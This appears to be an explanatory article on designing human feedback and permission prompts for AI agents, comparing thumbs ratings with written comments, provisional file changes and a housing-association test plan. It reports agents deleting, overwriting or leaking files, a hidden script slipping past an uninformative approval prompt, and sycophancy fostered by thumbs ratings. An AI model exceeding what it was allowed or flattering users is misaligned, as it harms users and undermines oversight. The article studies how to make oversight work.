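| | Ask about everything | A model screens first | User sets rules in advance |
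|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Screening removed almost half of the prompts, and the small drop in protection could be due to chance. The screening model passed all seven unrequested actions on to the user, so any that went ahead did so because the user approved them.

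Setting rules in advance worked worst because most of the rules only postponed the decision. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan can't explain the difference, some of the rules group joined later without random assignment, and nobody's real money was at stake. Still, a designer who offers "ask" as the cautious middle setting should show people what they will have to decide later.

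### Grouping requests and showing effects

A group of related actions is more meaningful for people to judge than a single command. Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its commands. Plans are easier to compare with what the user wanted, although people may also reject them over matters of taste unrelated to safety.

People shouldn't have to check too many steps at once. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at points during a task to confirming it once at the end. Confirming along the way also took less time overall, especially when the agent made an early mistake that it would otherwise have built on.

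The wording of the approval request also matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of these reports, the approval prompt was uninformative. In one of their examples, an ordinary command to build a program also runs a hidden script that reads the user's password key and changes their settings. The prompt shows only the build command, so even an expert who read every word could approve it.

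Their alternative, YoloFS, lets the agent work on a provisional copy of the files. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the agent still needs the user's permission to open sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight once it could see the effects. In the other three, the damage remained provisional, so the user could still reject it.

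On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 permission answers per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. That count leaves out the final review, and a script gave all the answers. Zhong and colleagues showed that people would face fewer prompts, but did not test how well people would judge the changes. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of effects, such as the price of a purchase, and blocked most unrequested actions when asked about each one. But 18 prompts are too few for much of a habit to form.

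| Design | When to use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about consequential actions | By default, for any agent that acts often | The filter lets a harmful action through and nobody sees it |
| Approve a plan or a group of changes | Steps that belong together; check partway through long tasks | One bad item hides among many good ones |
| Show effects in place of commands | Whenever the software can work them out or make the changes provisional | Effects it can't undo, such as leaked data or sent messages |

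These designs work well together. A request might show "This will permanently delete 214 files, 12 of which have no backup" instead of a line of code. Those 12 files should come first on the list.

Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals of permission requests as a stable preference, since the person may only have been tired. They also want people to be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. Two buttons, "not this time" and "find another way", would allow this. If a team trains on permission answers at all, it should start with refusals and interruptions, and treat a quick "yes" as permission to proceed rather than as praise.

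## Testing a simple channel against a richer one

People can give feedback by writing a comment, correcting a mistake, demonstrating the task, or asking for something "softer" or "faster". All of these take more effort than pressing a thumbs up button, so a designer needs to know whether they improve the system enough to justify that effort. A team can test this by giving each channel the same amount of human time and having people who did not train the system judge the resulting behaviour.

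### Counting minutes instead of answers

Suppose a thumb takes 5 seconds and a written comment takes a minute, on top of the time needed to watch or read the output. These times are invented. In half an hour, one person could give this many answers:

| | Three-second clips | Replies that take a minute to read |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down | 225 | 28 |
| Written comment | 29 | 15 |

If a study collects 15 answers of each kind about the long replies, the comment writers get 30 minutes and the thumbs group gets only 16. The comments will probably do better, but the study won't show whether another 14 minutes of thumbs would have closed the gap. Counting clicks instead favours the thumbs group. On the short clips, that group supplies nearly eight times as many answers, but one comment may explain what dozens of thumbs leave unclear.

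Comments add relatively little time when the output takes a long time to read, just as marking passages did for people judging long replies.

Even studies of clickable formats often measure feedback by the number of answers. Kharyal and colleagues did this in their simulations, and they point out that a person making comparisons would have to assess twice as many clips as someone giving the same number of ratings.

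### What richer feedback could gain in theory

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much easier a problem becomes as feedback gets richer. A learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps and S possible choices at each step. The paper measures difficulty as, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which the feedback on earlier attempts is never enough to determine how good the next one is.

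| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | With 10 choices and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

The last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows only the relative scale. If the feedback is only "wrong", the learner may have to try every combination. If the feedback also identifies the first mistake, the learner can fix one step at a time, with at most ten tries for each.

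However, a yes-or-no channel can achieve most of the same gain by asking about each step separately. With ten choices per step, asking "Is this step right?" about one choice at a time settles a step in at most nine answers, because the tenth choice wins by elimination. All five steps therefore take at most 45 answers. If thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings provide too little information, a designer should try asking about smaller pieces before asking people to write, provided that people can judge a step on its own.

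The theory also assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback points towards the truth on average. It covers the number of attempts but not the time a person needs to find the first mistake, even though finding it may be most of the person's work.

### Experiments with written comments

The largest gains come from Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They wanted a model to learn from comments during training and then do well without any, since users want a good answer on the first try. One of their two methods works like this:

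1. The model attempts a problem.
2. A critic comments on the attempt.
3. The model tries again with the comment in view.
4. Training makes good second attempts more likely when the model sees only the original problem.

In the last step, the software compares the score of each second attempt with the average score of the first attempts. The more usual comparison, with the other second attempts, fails when the comments work too well. If 95% of second attempts are right and the model makes eight, all eight are right 66% of the time. They then all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

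The other method trains the model to predict what the critic will write. The table compares both with ordinary reinforcement learning from scores alone.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | With comments (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2%, 88.0% |
| Shortest path through a grid | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0%, 90.5% |
| MATH500, a set of maths problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8%, 56.7% |
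| Story writing, scored out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8, 8.4 |

A right-or-wrong score is least informative on the puzzles. A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time gets at most 0.32 bits from each score on average, because nearly all the scores are "wrong". Song and colleagues offer another explanation for the smaller gains in maths: the test problems differed more from the training problems.

They also replaced the comments with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. With the same training method, this did worse than full comments, which is good evidence that the content of the comments mattered. But the critic model had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion. An ordinary user could not comment on a logic puzzle as quickly or as reliably, and the study did not measure human time.

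Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, found a much smaller difference when GPT-5-nano provided both the comments and the scores. They trained one model on the scores in the usual way. They trained another to produce each reply after seeing the comment on that reply, so that putting a favourable comment before a new problem would lead it to give a good answer. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 27.0% to 38.4% with scores and to 38.7% with comments.

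That is a tie. The comments were mostly general, such as "correct and clear", so they may have added little to a score. In a separate comparison, comments in the style of a casual user gave 32.8%, and those in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%. GPT-5-nano wrote both, so the comments differed in style but not in the knowledge behind them. The gap could be larger than 2.5 points if the casual comments came from people who don't know the answer.

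Written praise can also distort behaviour. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the model's replies kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length.

In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used written notes on earlier attempts to guide what a model tried next, and scores to determine what it learned. For a 14-billion-parameter model answering in one go, the average over four maths tests rose from 62.3% with scores alone to between 62.9% and 64.9% with both. The paper's summary reports gains of up to 9.27 points on one contest test, but its main results table shows at most 7.9 on that test, and 3.9 without a second round of self-correction. The model wrote the notes itself, so the study supports combining words with scores but gives no evidence for asking people to provide the words.

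### Corrections, demonstrations and attribute buttons

A person who recognises that something is wrong can give a thumbs down, but to correct it they also have to know what would be right. Someone who sees a robot arm miss a cup can say "a bit to the left", but many people who dislike a legal letter couldn't rewrite it.

Corrections from real people helped in the grid-world study by Solomon and colleagues, though only 65% of the resulting updates improved the agent across a range of boards. The study had no group giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't show whether simpler feedback would have done better in the same time. Training on corrections can also teach a model to copy, as it did in Li and colleagues' study. When they showed their model the right answer to a problem it was practising on, its training scores rose sharply, but its test scores were no better than with ordinary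 training. A system that learns from corrections should therefore be tested on tasks nobody has corrected.

Demonstrations can carry the most information, but they can also require the most from people. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations beat comparisons only when the simulated person was reliable. The 13-parameter adapter learned school maths better from right-or-wrong scores than from worked solutions, so more information doesn't guarantee more learning. Nobody could have demonstrated the backflip with the robot's own joints. Demonstrations probably suit physical tasks that the user already does well, and even then a few examples followed by quick judgements may be enough.

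Attribute buttons such as "softer" and "faster" convey more information than a thumbs up or down but less than a correction. If a robot has five adjustable attributes and each can go up or down, one press selects one of ten changes and carries up to 3.3 bits. Repeated presses can also find a particular value. Each "faster" or "slower" can halve the remaining range, so five reliable answers could narrow a range of 2 metres per second to about 0.06.

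However, the designer has to choose the attributes in advance and connect each label to something the system can change. "Softer" could mean less force, a quieter motor or a gentler voice. Changing one attribute may also affect others. When Luo and colleagues prompted their trained model with a comment that mentioned code, the share of its maths solutions containing code rose from 23% to 74%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 53.9%. The comment also called the code superfluous, which may explain part of the fall. Designers who use attribute buttons still need to check that the rest of the system's behaviour hasn't become worse.

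| Richer input | Result | Measured cost to people | Who gave the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on attempts (Song and colleagues) | Large gains on puzzles, 2 to 4 points on MATH500 | None | A larger model |
| Comments in place of scores (Luo and colleagues) | No clear difference | None | GPT-5-nano |
| Notes added to scores (Li and colleagues) | About 1 to 3 points in maths | None | The model itself |
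| Marked passages in long replies | 10.4 training pairs per comparison instead of one | 9% more time | People |
| Corrections in a grid world | 65% of updates helped in general | Not compared with thumbs | People |
| Demonstrations (Ghosal and colleagues) | Better than comparisons only from reliable people | None | Simulated people |

The most impressive gains came from models, and none of these studies compared a rich channel with a simple one given the same amount of human time.

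### How OpenAI's contractors rate replies

At least one large company pays for rich human judgements. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. Internal documents showed the contractors training the model to reduce its sycophancy, which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause.

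Clubic, a French technology site that draws on the same investigation, describes the procedure, though it puts the number of contractors at about a hundred. A contractor reads the user's request, sums up in one sentence what the user wanted, and compares four replies, noting at least three ways they match or miss the intended behaviour. The contractor scores each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and gives written reasons.

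Four scores on a seven-point scale carry at most 11.2 bits of information. The reasons can add details the scores leave out, such as whether a reply lost points for flattery or for a missing source. The contractors also apply a written standard, whereas a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down reflects whatever that user cared about.

This costs a lot. One worker reported earning over $50 an hour, so if each set of four replies took ten minutes, it would cost more than $8. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, a reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. The project also ignores factual errors unless they are obvious, so reviewers could give a high score to a reply with a convincing error.

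Users also give up much more privacy than they would with a stored thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal details first, but it acknowledged to Cox that some get through.

The scheme shows that OpenAI considers detailed judgements worth paying for. It isn't evidence that they are more useful than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for the same money, because the reports don't compare the two. The raters were also paid to follow long guidelines, unlike the non-experts that most products depend on.

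### A test plan

For example, a housing association whose assistant answers tenants' questions about repairs and rent might want to know whether to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or written comments.

1. **Set up the arms.** One group of tenants gives thumbs and another gives thumbs with written comments. A third arm is the original assistant with no new feedback, which shows whether either channel helped at all.
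2. **Recruit and assign people at random.** They should be tenants who have never trained a system and have no connection to the team. If people chose their own arm, keen writers would end up giving comments.
3. **Match the time.** Everyone gets 30 minutes, including instructions, reading and fixing slips. The software stops at 30 minutes, however many answers people have given.
4. **Train several systems per arm.** The team divides each arm into at least ten groups of ten people and trains one system on each group's answers. Both arms start from the same model and get the same effort in tuning the learning method, which the team does beforehand on separate data.
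5. **Bring in new judges.** Other tenants compare replies to new questions, one from each arm, without knowing which is which. Staff check a sample of the replies against the tenancy rules, because tenants may prefer a confident mistake.
6. **Measure workload.** Participants fill in a short questionnaire about effort and frustration straight afterwards. The team also counts those who gave up and keeps their answers in the results.
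7. **Follow up.** A week or more after tenants use the trained assistants for real problems, the team checks the repair records to see how many had to ask again.

If one arm needs better-paid people, the team should match the arms on spending as well as time. One hour at $50 costs more than three hours at $15, the hourly rate some online studies pay.

Participants in both arms need to complete the workload questionnaire. Kharyal and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about a task's demands. Their participants reported low effort but scored their own success at only 4.9 out of 7. Because there was no second format for comparison, neither result shows whether ratings were the better choice.

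### How many comparisons the test needs

If the channels are equally good, each should win half of the judges' comparisons. To detect a true win rate of p, the team needs about this many independent comparisons:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists. For p = 0.55, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.42)², or about 1.96, and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 780.

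| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

If judges call one reply in five a tie, the team has to collect about 980 comparisons to get 780 with a winner.

Comparisons of the same two systems aren't independent. If one group of tenants happens to give unusually good feedback, every judge who sees its system will be more likely to favour it. Suppose such luck moves the win rate by about 7 points from one pair of systems to the next. With ten pairs and 78 comparisons of each, the 780 judgements provide only as much information as about 310 independent ones.

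Adding judges can't fully fix this, because with ten pairs of groups, even an unlimited number of comparisons would give only as much information as 500 independent ones. The team would need about 26 groups per arm and 2,000 comparisons to detect a 55% win rate. A 60% win rate is a more realistic target, for which ten groups per arm and at least 310 comparisons are enough. Ten groups in each of the two trained arms would require 200 people and 100 hours in total, which would cost $1,500 at $15 an hour.

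The team should also decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the richer channel. If 780 independent comparisons split evenly, the 95% interval for the comments' win rate runs from 46.5% to 53.5%, which rules out 55%. If only 100 split evenly, the interval runs from 40% to 60%, so comments could still be clearly better.

### Why simulated raters can't settle it

This test would take an afternoon with language models in place of tenants, and much of the field does something similar. In the review cited by Kharyal and colleagues, fewer than half of the methods had been tested on people other than their authors.

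Simulation is especially misleading for this question because it leaves out the extra effort people put into rich feedback. A model can write a comment about as easily as it presses a button, and it doesn't skip the text box out of boredom. Suppose a simulation shows that one comment teaches as much as two thumbs. In half an hour of rating long replies, a person can write 15 comments, equivalent to 30 thumbs, or give 28 thumbs, so the two channels are nearly equal. If people's comments are only 70% as useful as the model's, the 15 comments are equivalent to 21 thumbs, and the simple channel teaches more.

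Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between systems trained on simulated ratings and those trained on ratings from people. That is reassuring for their method, but the result comes from eight people judging robots on tasks with a measurable goal. Even on those tasks, people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores. Someone judging the tone of a letter would have no such score to guide them.

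A team can still use simulated raters to find bugs and tune the learning methods before recruiting anyone. Simulated raters can also show how well a feedback format could work at best, with a tireless, well-informed person. If comments don't work better than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings even then, there is little reason to ask tenants for them.

### One bit by default, more when it counts

A channel can combine simple and rich feedback by asking for a thumbs up or down by default and adding a question only when the answer is surprising or the stakes are high.

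The team can measure surprise in bits and ask a follow-up question whenever an answer carries more than 2 bits, meaning the system gave it a probability below 25%. Suppose the housing assistant writes 1,000 replies, everyone rates them, 90% of the tenants are satisfied, and people press the wrong button 5% of the time.

| | Thumb up | Thumb down |
|---|---|---|
| 900 satisfied tenants | 855 | 45 |
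| 100 dissatisfied tenants | 5 | 95 |

If the system can't distinguish between the replies, it assigns each one a 14% chance of a thumbs down. A thumbs down then carries 2.8 bits and triggers the follow-up, while a thumbs up carries only 0.2 bits. Nearly a third of the thumbs down (45 of 140) are mistakes, so the follow-up should include the option "I pressed the wrong button". The other options could be "wrong information", "didn't answer my question", "not how I like it" and "something else", with an optional text box.

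The team also marks 50 of the replies as high-stakes because they concern gas, eviction or money owed. About 7 of these will already have a thumbs down, which leaves about 43 more follow-ups. Another 20 replies, chosen at random from the rest, also get a follow-up, because a convincing mistake gets the thumbs up that the system predicted and would otherwise never prompt a question.

That makes 203 follow-ups. If a thumb takes 5 seconds and a follow-up takes 20, the tenants spend about 2.5 hours giving feedback, compared with almost 7 if everyone answered both. The saving is large because the tenants had to read the replies anyway, so their reading time doesn't count as extra work. Paid raters who spend a minute reading each reply would save a much smaller share of their time, so the team might as well ask them more.

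Staff should also check the high-stakes replies, because a tenant may be happy with dangerous advice, such as being told that a smell of gas can wait until Monday.

The surprise rule needs a system that can already predict people's answers. At the start, the system may give thumbs up and thumbs down a 50% chance each, so neither answer carries more than one bit and no follow-up question appears. The team should instead ask the follow-up question about a random fifth of the replies until the system's predictions have proved accurate on answers it hasn't learned from.

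People may also learn that a thumbs down brings up another question and start pressing thumbs up to avoid it. The software should save the rating before showing the question, let people dismiss the question with one tap, and ask each person no more than once a day. If thumbs down become rarer after the team adds the question, but staff find as many faults as before in a random sample of replies, people are probably avoiding the question and the team should ask it less often.
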